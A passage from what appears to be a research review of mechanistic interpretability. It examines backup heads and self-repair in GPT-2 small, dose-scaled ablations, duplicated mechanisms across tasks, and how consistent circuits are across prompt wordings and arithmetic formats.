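Gong and colleagues prove that measuring one component at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. For example, suppose component P outputs 2, while its backup B and an irrelevant part N each output 1. A later step passes on the larger of P and B and ignores N, so the result is 2, and removing either B or N alone doesn't change it. Slightly changing either one also has no effect, so gradient-based methods cannot tell them apart, and their activations are identical. If P is absent, the result is 1, and removing B lowers it to 0, while removing N still has no effect.

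To test the method on GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and ranked the other 141 heads by score. They measured how highly the eight known backups ranked using ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking gives 0.5.

| Ranking method | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Best measurement of single heads in the intact model | 0.665 |
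| Size of each head's effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in each head's effect (the new score) | 0.941 |
| The new score after removing other heads instead of the name movers | 0.40 |

The last row is a control. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these sets did not expose the backups, so the high score depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much their removal disrupts the model.

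Normalisation does not explain the result either. When Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation at its original values, the ROC-AUC rose to 0.983.

The 0.941 is less surprising given that Wang and colleagues had defined the backups by their direct effects after the same ablation, so a score based on what changes after that ablation was likely to find them. A simpler method, which looks for heads that are active at the same time as the name movers in the intact model, scored 0.93. The proof shows that measurements of single components can miss backups, but the backups in GPT-2 small are easy to detect in the intact model.

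A second experiment avoids this circularity and shows that the eight top-scoring heads do much of the repair. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held those eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, which prevented them from compensating. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90. It fell by 0.27 on average, with wide variation, when they held eight random heads fixed instead, and by 0.57 when they held the known backups fixed.

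The selected heads are not simply the known backups. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with either the selected heads or the known backups, and compared the effects. The logit differences were 0.99 apart, only modestly closer than the 1.24 for random heads.

Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. In 12 further tests, which also covered inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads, the score agreed with the measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to an induction circuit completed it better than adding random heads did. In five of the eight, it also worked better than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads.

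### Repair as a response already present

The known backups contributed 0.57 to the logit difference before anyone removed the name movers, so they were already partly active. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that in much apparent self-repair, a later component already offsets an earlier one in the intact model. They argue that ablating the earlier component removes this offset, which makes the later one seem to compensate for the loss.

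An ordinary ablation cannot test this account because it compares only the intact network with the ablated one. A component that switches on after damage and one that always responds in proportion to its input would both contribute more after the ablation, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the intervention.

Their main task was to judge whether a statement is true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons (the core) that accounted for 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

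Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the partner. Let m be the midpoint of the two and Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to a value v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, which removes the information about which of the two statements the model is reading. A dose of −1 gives it the partner's value, which reverses the signal.

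Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so m = 2.5 and Δ = −3. Zero ablation on the true statement gives a dose of 2 × 2.5 / (−3) ≈ −1.67. Zeroing the neuron therefore reverses its signal and overshoots its value on the false statement, though a researcher might think it had only removed the signal.

Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference prompts are balanced, but the dose can be far from 0 for a pair with a small contrast, and it reached a magnitude of 5.1 in these experiments. Replacing the activation with one from a random prompt of the same task gives a dose near 1 or −1, depending on whether that prompt has the same answer. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda described as noise.

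They then measured the contribution of later neurons and other small parts of the model at each dose. The contribution of part r is the loss in the model's preference for the right verdict when r takes the activation it would have on the partner statement, under the matching intervention. They found that it roughly followed a straight line:

contribution of r = own + γλ

Here "own" is r's contribution when the core's signal is absent, and γ is how strongly r responds to that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call r a counterweight if γ is negative, which means r contributes more as the signal weakens, and a relay if γ is positive.

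One neuron in Mistral-7B, for example, has the fitted line −0.39 − 0.40λ, so it contributes about −0.79 in the intact model (λ = 1) and −0.39 when the core's signal is gone (λ = 0). It works against the right verdict in both cases. Its contribution rises by 0.40 when the signal is removed because the neuron already responded negatively to that signal in the intact model. A researcher who saw only the rise in an ablation study might call the neuron a backup.

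Of 81 later parts that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65 to 91% of the variance at the two half doses, depending on the model. The proportion of counterweights does not generalize to whole models, because Ahmad and colleagues selected parts whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth.

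The evidence for a gradual response is stronger than the evidence for a straight line. A curve through the same three points predicted the half doses better, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, and the line failed beyond a dose of −1. Averaging may also hide abrupt switching, since a part that switched on at a different dose for each prompt could still have a smooth average response.

They also tested the Mary task in GPT-2 small by changing the output of two name movers. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The negative name mover that performs copy suppression had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. This fits McDougall and colleagues' account of the head, because it has less to suppress when the name movers promote "Mary" less strongly.

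The steepest slope for a backup name mover was only −0.13. Five of the seven backups in later layers followed the law, and the other two barely responded. A negative slope does not necessarily mean that these heads oppose the right answer, because a head that supports "Mary" a little in the intact model, and more as the name movers weaken, also has a negative slope. The dose account therefore suggests that backups take over gradually, starting before the name movers fail completely, and does not show that backups are an illusion.

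This is compatible with the results of Gong and colleagues, who found that the backups' response grew with the number of name movers removed. Ahmad and colleagues also say that their results do not rule out components that become active only after an ablation.

The unequal doses are the larger problem for evidence from reuse. If zeroing a head gives a dose of 0 in one task and −1.67 in another, its counterweights will respond more strongly in the second task even if every connection is the same. A researcher could mistake this for a difference between the circuits. Even within the Mary task, mean ablation gave one of the two name movers a dose outside −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs, and the other on 8%.

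### A search that found almost no backup

Some tasks may have no backup circuit. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four models select between living and non-living continuations. "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a living noun such as "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a non-living one such as "storm". In each model, they found a circuit that recovered at least 85% of the difference between two such prompts.

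They then deleted the circuit's connections and ran the same search on what was left. In every model, the best replacement recovered less than 0.05% of the difference. When they deleted only the 20 most important connections, the best replacement recovered between 1.6% and 5.6%.

Punzo and colleagues conclude that the original connections are necessary, but they note that a backup might still appear with a different measure of success or different sentences, or might be spread over a much larger set of connections.

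The choice of which connections to delete is also a problem. The link from the input to the first MLP block was among the most important in these circuits, but many unrelated tasks depend on it too. Deleting it would probably disable any backup that also needed the first MLP block, and the search would then find nothing even if the model had a second mechanism for animacy. A better test would delete only the connections specific to the task.

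### What a reuse study should do about redundancy

A reuse study should measure each component in two conditions. In the first, the researcher ablates the component while holding possible backups at their normal outputs, which shows what it contributes in the intact model. In the second, the researcher removes the components it might replace, then measures how much its importance grows. Overlap between tasks in the first condition is evidence of shared normal use, and overlap in the second is evidence of shared spare capacity. Listing both kinds of overlap together produces the error with B in the two-task example.

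The procedure has to be the same for both tasks, because searching for backups in only one will itself make the circuits differ. The ablations should also be equally strong, which is easiest to achieve by using activations from paired prompts that differ in the relevant fact. If there is no natural pair, repeating the comparison with more than one kind of ablation would at least show whether the overlap between the circuits depends on the method.

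Holding other components fixed creates combinations of activations that the model would not normally produce, and it blocks the tested component's ordinary indirect effects along with the repair. A researcher should therefore hold only the suspected backups fixed and compare the result with holding random components from the same layers fixed.

Researchers also need a rule for when they may appeal to redundancy. Otherwise, they could attribute any missing overlap to an unseen backup component, and no result would count against reuse. Pandey, for example, suggests that other heads took over in the two large Llama models. If so, removing the shared sycophancy heads should have the expected effect when those other heads are held at their normal outputs. If it does not, the failed ablation should count against the shared circuit.

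## Networks that solve the same subproblem with separate parts

The argument from unification assumes that networks tend to reuse real mechanisms. The main threat to this assumption is duplication, where a network uses different parts to perform the same operation in different tasks. Each copy is in normal use, unlike a backup.

### Two separate adders

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber ran an early test of this assumption in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020). They studied individual weights, the numbers that a network learns in training, which are much smaller units than attention heads. After training a network, they froze its weights and trained a mask that kept or deleted each one. The mask had to preserve performance on one part of the task while keeping as few weights as possible, so the remaining weights were roughly the subnetwork for that part.

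One study tested separately whether networks use different weights for different functions (specialisation) and the same weights for the same function (reuse). In the reuse test, a network had to add two pairs of two-digit numbers and give the last two digits of each sum. Each pair had its own input and output units, but the operation was identical, so one adder would have been enough. The researchers trained a feedforward network, which saw one pair at a time, and an LSTM, a type of network that works in steps and could have added the pairs one after the other.

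| Weights left in the network | Feedforward, pair 1 | Feedforward, pair 2 | LSTM, pair 1 | LSTM, pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those for pair 1 | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except those for pair 1 | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Only those for pair 2 | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| All except those for pair 2 | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

Guessing would score 1%. Deleting the weights for one pair hardly affected the other, so the networks had learned addition twice. Someone who relied on the unification criterion instead of running this test would have wrongly preferred the explanation with a single adder.

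Some of this separation was inevitable, because the pairs had separate input and output connections. Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated the test, deleting pair 1's weights only from the layers between input and output. The LSTM scored 97% on pair 2 and 16% on pair 1. The feedforward network scored 62% on pair 2 and 7% on pair 1, so its two adders were less independent.

They also checked that their masks could detect sharing. After training a feedforward network, they copied one pair's input and output weights over the other's, so that the middle layers had no information about which pair they were processing. The masks then showed almost complete sharing in those layers. Training could have reached a solution that used one adder for both pairs but did not.

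In the specialisation test, a network had to add or multiply two numbers, using the same input and output units for both operations. Deleting the weights for addition reduced accuracy on multiplication to 69% in the feedforward network and 6% in the LSTM. The networks had therefore separated two identical operations more cleanly than two different ones. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on what the network computed. This counts against both premises of the argument from unification, since the networks did not reuse the same weights for the same function but did share weights between different functions.

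These experiments are from 2020, before researchers had traced circuits in large language models. The double-addition result probably overstates the problem for transformers, because a transformer applies the same weights at every token and so can use the same components for two additions in different parts of a prompt. But Csordás and colleagues also tested small transformers that translated commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and found weights that served only particular combinations of words. Masks trained on some of the commands deleted weights that the network needed for others, although the same rules applied to all of them.

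### Later searches for shared parts

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) replied that Csordás and colleagues had compared different sets of commands but not looked for the subroutines within them, such as a general "repeat" operation. They trained image networks to find the odd one out among four pictures, three of which showed one shape inside another and touching it. They searched for one subnetwork that detects "inside" and another that detects "touching". They did the same for grammatical agreement in a small language model.

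In many cases, the network contained a subnetwork that performed one subroutine much better than the other, and deleting it mainly harmed that subroutine. However, in a task that combined touching with the number of shapes, some image networks had a compact subnetwork for touching but not for number. Three sets of results did not differ significantly from those of untrained networks. Pretraining made the separation more reliable in language models but not in image networks.

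This is evidence that networks break a task into parts, as a circuit explanation requires. Lepori and colleagues did not test whether the "inside" subnetwork from one task also works in another, so the result is not evidence of reuse.

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* provides better evidence of reuse, from GPT-2 small. The model had to continue sequences of numerals, number words and months whose members were scattered among other words. Three attention heads after the first few layers were important for all three kinds of sequence. The table shows how much removing each head from the circuit reduced the logit difference.

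| Head | Apparent function | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | Connects neighbouring members of a sequence | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | Brings the most recent members to the end of the prompt | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | Attends to the last member and promotes the next one | 35% | 28% | 43% |

To test what head 4.4 responds to, the researchers gave the model months in order and numerals out of order in the same prompt. The head linked the months to each other but did not link the numerals to each other, so it seems to detect sequences and not just words of the same type.

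MLP block 9 mattered even more, since removing it reduced performance by over 90%. When the researchers converted the residual stream to logits after each layer, the correct next member usually became the top prediction only after this block. The block is unlikely to be generic, since removing it made little difference in the Mary task.

Similar heads appeared in Llama-2-7B. Removing the heads in any one of its sequence circuits also made the model fail 92 to 100% of two-digit sums and subtractions, compared with 20 to 33% after removing random heads. Arithmetic and sequences may therefore share a mechanism, but the circuits could also contain generic heads. Removing the same heads on prompts unrelated to numbers would help distinguish these possibilities.

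A model can also use mostly separate components for different cases of a single narrow skill. *Failure by Interference* (2025) examined how language models close one, two, three or four brackets in computer code. Most of the components that promoted the right answer did so reliably for only one of these cases, while a smaller group did so for several.

### Combining circuits for editing strings

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, chose tasks that should share parts if any tasks do. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying, repeating or reversing a string. They used masks to find a circuit for each operation, as Csordás and colleagues did, but applied the masks to activations instead of weights.

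The copy circuit was the smallest and lay largely inside the others. The repeat circuit copied strings with 90% accuracy, but the copy circuit could not repeat them, although repeating a string only requires copying it twice. We would expect this if the repeat circuit contains a copying operation and something that restarts it.

Overlap between circuits predicted poorly whether they could do each other's tasks. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end had Jaccard indices of 0.36 to 0.42, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 for most pairs. The largest of the ten circuits kept 39% of the activations, so chance would give an index of at most about 0.24. These three circuits overlapped more than chance can explain, but they did worse on each other's tasks than several circuits that overlapped less.

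A circuit can also look transferable because two tasks have similar answers. Mondorf and colleagues found that the copy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.64 on the swapping task when they scored every symbol, but 0.01 when they scored only the symbols where the two tasks have different answers. Most of the apparent transfer came from the middle of the string, which swapping leaves unchanged.

They also merged pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that was in either circuit. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform "echo", which copies a string and then adds its last symbol again, but the merged circuit did so with 78% accuracy. The merged circuit was less accurate at copying than the repeat circuit, at 80% compared with 90%.

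This could mean the two circuits contain operations that combine into echo. But the model had already learned echo in training, and Mondorf and colleagues suggest that merging may shift the activations towards a task the model can solve. The merged circuit may then contain enough of the model's existing echo mechanism to perform echo. Success on an operation the model had never learned would be stronger evidence of composition.

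### Two ways to put an object in a box

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied larger language models and found shared and duplicated parts in the same pair of circuits. Its prompts first describe what is in several boxes ("the peach is in Box 1"), then change it ("Put the watch into Box 1"), and end with "Box 1 contains the". The correct answer includes both objects.

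Path patching in CodeLlama-13B revealed one circuit for the object in the description and another for the object put in later. Both circuits had the same four stages, which the table lists in order.

| Stage | What the heads do | Heads in the description circuit | Heads in the "put" circuit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Link an object's position to the box mentioned with it | 10 | 21 | Small |
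| Relay | Carry that position to the box number in the final question | 25 | 40 | Small |
| Lookup | Carry it on to the last word of the prompt | 26 | 20 | Larger |
| Copying | Attend to the object and raise its logit | 45 | 37 | Largest |

The circuits therefore start with mostly different heads and end with many of the same ones. To find out whether the different heads do the same job, Tang and colleagues used a swapping test from *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), which compared how models handle a task in images and in text. They took one circuit, replaced its heads at a single stage with those from the other circuit, and disabled all heads outside this mixed circuit. Then they measured how often the right object was among the model's top two predictions.

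The swap worked best for the binding heads, even though the two circuits shared few of them. This suggests that the model has two sets of heads that bind objects to boxes, one for each kind of sentence. The evidence is stronger the more accuracy falls when the binding heads are removed altogether, because a swap proves little if the circuit works without them.

The two circuits also send information in the same format. Tang and colleagues searched for a small set of directions in the residual stream that carry the position of the object in the description. Patching only those directions worked just as well for the object added later, and the reverse also held. The later heads can therefore use positions from either source.

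Gemma-2-2B's circuits also overlapped mostly in the two later stages, but swapping worked for every stage except the relay. Neither model does the whole task well. CodeLlama's first word was a correct object 91% of the time, but it listed everything in the box only about 19% of the time, often giving the objects from one kind of sentence and omitting the others.

The same study found reuse across other instructions. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", the models mark the jar as removed at the word "jar", and erasing that mark makes them predict the jar again. Erasing it had a similar effect when an instruction moved an object out of a box. The mark is not tied to a particular box, so Tang and colleagues predicted that if a hat was in Box 3, a mistaken instruction to remove it from Box 0 would stop the model from predicting it in Box 3. This happened in 84% of cases in CodeLlama-13B and 49%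 in Llama-3.1-70B.

### What favours sharing and what prevents it

Csordás and colleagues suggested that networks duplicate functions because routing is difficult. To use one adder for two pairs of numbers, a network must bring both pairs to the adder in the same format and send each result to the right place. Ordinary weights transform information as they move it, so preserving the format is hard to learn. The two box circuits fit this explanation, since they share the later stages, where both positions are already in the same format.

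A network can also have reusable parts that it doesn't reuse. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026), researchers trained one network on several arithmetic operations, with a penalty that favours sparse connections, and extracted a component for each operation. They then connected these components to calculate a² + ab in two ways, as a(a + b) and as the sum of its two terms. The components remained useful without retraining, but the researchers, rather than the network, supplied the routing between them.

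Restricting which tokens a network can attend to may make a common format more likely. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) compared two small models that predicted text about equally well, one of which could attend only to nearby tokens. In the restricted model, the representation of a function at the end of a prompt also worked in other contexts, but the unrestricted model's representation at that point was much less reusable.

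Limited capacity also seems to encourage sharing. Csordás and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained it on further versions of the task, each with the pixels scrambled differently. A new first layer could have unscrambled the image and left the rest of the network unchanged, but each version shared few weights with earlier ones (less than 20%, they report) until the network ran out of free weights. It then had no alternative to sharing, because the researchers had frozen the weights used by earlier versions.

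Limited capacity does not always lead a network to reuse one mechanism. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) gave language models several copies of the same vocabulary, so that "apple" was a different token in each copy, and divided ordinary English text evenly among them. A model that recognised the copies as equivalent would have performed as well as one trained with a single vocabulary. With eight copies, a model of 42 million parameters took five times as many steps to reach the same prediction error as with one, and its final error was higher. Duplicating the vocabulary impaired learning in a similar way in models with up to about a billion parameters.

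These models had trained for so long that lack of capacity limited their performance, but they still did not merge the copies. When Howe and Wingate gave every copy of a word the same starting vector, the disadvantage disappeared. As with the copied weights in the addition network, a shared solution existed, but training from an ordinary random start did not find it. Howe and Wingate mostly measured prediction error rather than which parts the models used, so this is indirect evidence of duplication.

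Showing a model that two copies correspond was often not enough either. Howe and Wingate added passages that gave the same text in two vocabularies. The models soon learned to translate almost perfectly, but in a model of 15 million parameters the added passages reduced the disadvantage of having separate copies only when there were eight copies. With stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 75% of the data in translated pairs, six copies were enough. Howe and Wingate had no definite explanation for why more copies help.

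There is little evidence about the effect of task frequency. Howe and Wingate argue that if a model shares nothing between two forms of the same material, a form that makes up 1% of the data could take 100 times as much data to learn. If so, sharing should be most valuable for rare tasks. But they divided their data evenly among the copies, so their main experiments do not test this.

Layer order can force a transformer to duplicate a mechanism. A transformer can use one multiplier in a single layer to calculate a × b at one token and c × d at another. But for a × b × c, as Csordás and colleagues point out, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer, with different weights.

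The same problem affects questions such as "Who is Bob's boss's best friend?" The model first has to look up Bob's boss, then that person's best friend. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) compares how much a model would have to store. With N people and R relationships, such as "boss" or "best friend", one table of facts takes about

N × R × log₂ N bits

while memorising the answer to every two-step question takes R times as much. For 1,000 people and 10 relationships, that is about 100,000 bits compared with a million. A transformer cannot send the first answer back to a table in earlier layers, so it seems to need a second copy of the table in later ones. Two copies would take about 200,000 bits, which is still far less than memorising every answer.

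*Hopping Too Late* (2024) supports this account. When a model failed a two-step question, the researchers took an activation from a later layer and fed it into an earlier one. This often produced the right answer, which suggests the early layers contained the necessary facts but the later ones did not.

Position in the network cannot be the whole explanation. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, they would be in the right order half the time, and models should answer about half of such questions. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained the first set of facts into the early layers and the second set into the later ones, and the model still could not combine them. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) ties this to the routing problem by proving, for a simplified transformer, that the model can combine the facts only if the first answer resembles the form of input the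 second lookup uses.

Two-step questions remain difficult without written intermediate steps. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50% on a very simple version without background text, and smaller ones did little better than guessing.

### What a failure to find reuse means

When a component does not recur in a second task, the original interpretation may fit only the first task, or the network may have a duplicate that does the same job in the second. In the box circuits, a researcher who compared only the binding heads would have found little overlap and might have concluded that the two kinds of sentence require different operations, but the swapping test suggested that they require the same ones.

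The search may also have used the wrong unit or looked in the wrong place. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) found that functions that share many neurons often depend on separate directions in the activations. For example, removing some directions from a language model affected grammar more than meaning, and removing others did the reverse. Comparing neurons would not have revealed this separation. In the box circuits, different heads sent positions along the same directions, a similarity that comparing heads did not reveal. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* appropriately concludes only that its unrestricted model had no reusable representation at the point tested.

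Duplication, like hidden backups, makes a failure to recur weaker evidence against the mechanism. If it lowered the probability that a real mechanism's parts recur from 0.8 to 0.3 in the earlier calculation, a failure would divide the odds by only about 1.4. A recurrence would still multiply them by 6, instead of 16. The studies here do not give an actual rate, and it probably differs between early and late stages of a circuit, as it did for the boxes.

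Before counting a failure to find reuse against an interpretation, a researcher should try swapping the parts between the two tasks, using other heads from the same layers as a control. If the swap works, it supports the description of the operation even though the components differ. If it fails, the claim that both tasks use the operation is weaker, but the explanation of the first task keeps any support from its own tests. Explanations that predict reuse are an exception. If a researcher claims that one particular head copies names wherever the model needs to copy a name, a task where a different head does the copying is direct evidence against that claim.

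## One task across wordings, formats and languages

Two tasks may call for different parts of a network, so a circuit that does not recur in a second task can still be a correct explanation of the first. Changing only the wording of a task is a different test, because the behaviour stays the same. If a circuit stops working when the prompt begins with "After" instead of "When", it was probably specific to one sentence template.

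Suppose the first name is the second word in all of a researcher's prompts. A head that attends to the first name would then behave identically to one that always attends to the second word, and the researcher could tell them apart only by trying new wordings. But new wordings do not rule out generic components. Li and Subramani's circuits of whole components, for example, were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to their tasks.

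### Prompts that repeat both names

Wang and colleagues summarised the Mary circuit as a three-step procedure: find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. This procedure gives no answer if both names occur twice, for example because the prompt also mentions that Mary was happy. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small makes more mistakes on such prompts. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) also ran the circuit on them, using 200 prompts of each kind.

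| Names in the prompt | Model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference | Logit difference of a circuit found for these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John" twice, "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | (the original circuit) |
| Both twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "John" twice, "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model still preferred the right name. Its logit difference of 2.12 gives "Mary" about 89% of the two names' combined probability, compared with 97% on the original prompts. But the circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain, and on prompts that named Mary three times, its logit difference was 2.6 times the model's.

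Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. To run a circuit alone, researchers replace everything outside it with average activations. In the original circuit, the second "John" is the only word with a connection to the duplicate-token heads. The averages therefore erase the information that "Mary" also occurs twice, and the circuit suppresses "John" as usual. In the full model, inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it attends more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary". Two other inhibition heads strongly favour the second "John" even in the full model, which helps explain why the model usually succeeds.

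Comparing the circuit with the full model on the same prompts revealed the problem. A researcher who checked only whether the circuit still gave the right answer would have counted the result as successful reuse.

They then used path patching to search for circuits again on the new prompts. The same heads had the largest effects at each stage, and both new circuits contain all 26 original heads. One circuit adds only 10 connections, which carry information from the second "Mary" to the duplicate-token and previous-token heads, so the original 110 connections make up 92% of it. The other has those 10 and 10 more for the third "Mary", so the original connections make up 85% of it.

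The researchers built the new circuits by adding to the old one, so the complete overlap in heads was partly a result of the procedure. The path patching is better evidence because it covered every head in the model and could have found heads outside the old circuit. The new prompts also differed from the old ones by only one or two short sentences.

The list of heads therefore still held after the change, as did most of what Wang and colleagues had said about each head's function. The three-step procedure did not hold, because it does not specify which of two repeated names to discard. Word order seems to partly determine the model's output in this case. With both names repeated, the model's logit difference was 2.83 when "Mary" came first and 1.20 when "John" did. Head 2.2, a previous-token head, gave about twice as much attention to whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues left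 a fuller account to later work.

A small experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 repeated the correct name less conspicuously, by having John and Mary go to "Mary Park" instead of, say, "Cedar Park". Across 128 matched pairs of prompts, GPT-2's accuracy went from 95.4% to 94.5%, a difference of about one prompt, and the logit difference fell by only 0.23 on average. The duplicate-token heads responded to the extra "Mary" about as strongly as to a repeated subject, but the inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John", so detecting a repeated name is not enough to suppress it. The author did no patching and left open what else the inhibition heads depend on. The model may treat "Mary Park" as the name of a place.

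### Circuits that change with the template

Name order also affects the original task, where only one name occurs twice. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt, using both name orders and 15 wordings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups by name order, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller groups by wording.

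Name mover 9.9 was important in both of GPT-2 small's prompt groups, but it found the right name in different ways. When the right name came second, earlier heads marked it as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 attended to it because of that mark. When the right name came first, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. These descriptions of the signals are only suggestive because a language model wrote them, but the signals themselves had a negative cosine similarity. A list of shared heads would not reveal that different mechanisms direct the head to perform the same function.

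Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompt templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between the groups. They argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because people can phrase it in countless ways.

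That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because circuits that share few connections can still perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues found this for both subject–verb agreement and copying. In all five Pythia models, the circuits differed but worked on each other's inputs, and a shared core recovered nearly all of their accuracy. However, they varied word frequency rather than the template, so the two studies don't contradict each other. In one case described by Wu and colleagues, patching a circuit from another prompt to favour plural verbs made the model favour singular ones. Running each group's circuit on the other group's prompts would show whether this is typical.

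Some researchers suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* argues that the scope of a circuit should depend on which examples share a computation, not on a label chosen in advance. This could prevent researchers from merging several mechanisms into one circuit. But if a task includes only the prompts that use a circuit, the circuit recurs across the task by definition, so its recurrence is not evidence for an interpretation. To avoid this, a researcher could state what the prompts have in common and predict from that which new prompts will use the circuit.

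Circuits also vary between samples of prompts with the same wording, so researchers need to know how much of the difference between wordings is noise. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this for circuits that language models use to grade text. Circuits found with paraphrased instructions overlapped with the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped with each other. Only renaming the labels of the prompt's fields reduced the overlap noticeably.

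Changing the answer format had a larger effect. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two sentences at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Of the 17 attention heads in its circuits for judging whether a sentence is grammatical, 3 were used for both ratings and yes-or-no answers, 9 only for ratings and 5 only for yes-or-no answers. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the model forms one judgement and then passes it through separate output mechanisms. In four of the five models they studied, removing the shared part lowered scores on general knowledge tests no more than removing a random set of the same size. But in three of those four, the shared part consisted entirely of MLP blocks, which appear in circuits for many unrelated tasks.

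### Sums in digits and in words

If a model uses one arithmetic mechanism for every format, how much it uses that mechanism should predict how well it does in a new format. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tests this in 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. It uses 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, each written in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals").

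They paired each problem x with a version x′ that had the opposite signs, such as 44 − 22. Let ŷ and ŷ′ be the model's own answers to the two versions. Its preference for the first answer when reading a prompt z is

m(z) = log P(ŷ | z) − log P(ŷ′ | z)

They rescaled this to a quantity M that is 1 on the original problem and 0 on the altered one. The score of neuron i is then

scoreᵢ = (aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x′)) × ∂M/∂aᵢ

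where aᵢ is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt and the derivative comes from the altered problem. The score estimates how much of the preference would return if the neuron had its original activation. Because the method uses the model's own answers, it also works in formats where the model is usually wrong. The circuit for a format is the top 1% of neurons by average score.

| Format | Median accuracy | Jaccard index with the digit circuit | Multiple of chance | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
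|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 29 | 0.75 (p = 0.003) |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 16 | 0.58 (p = 0.04) |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 14 | 0.47 (p = 0.10) |

The multiples are relative to a chance index of 0.005, calculated as if every neuron were equally likely to be in a circuit. An index of 0.145 means that the English and digit circuits share about a quarter of their neurons. In every model, the English circuit overlapped most with the digit circuit, and the Italian circuit overlapped least with it. Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate, although for Italian this correlation was not statistically significant.

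Low accuracy could itself reduce the overlap. The Italian circuits come mostly from problems that the models got wrong, and a wrong answer may not involve the arithmetic mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B, a digit circuit based only on wrong answers poorly predicted success in other formats. The correlations across models therefore do not establish that a missing circuit causes the errors.

The results for individual problems are more persuasive. De Varda and colleagues added up the scores of the digit circuit's neurons on each problem written in words to get the problem's loading. Problems the model solved had higher loadings than those it failed. The correlation between loading and success was significant in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian, with median correlations of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29.

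Accuracy was close to zero when the loading was low, and higher when it was high, though the model could still fail. A missing circuit therefore predicted failure better than an active one predicted success. We would expect this if the neurons are necessary but the model can still make errors elsewhere, for example by misreading a number.

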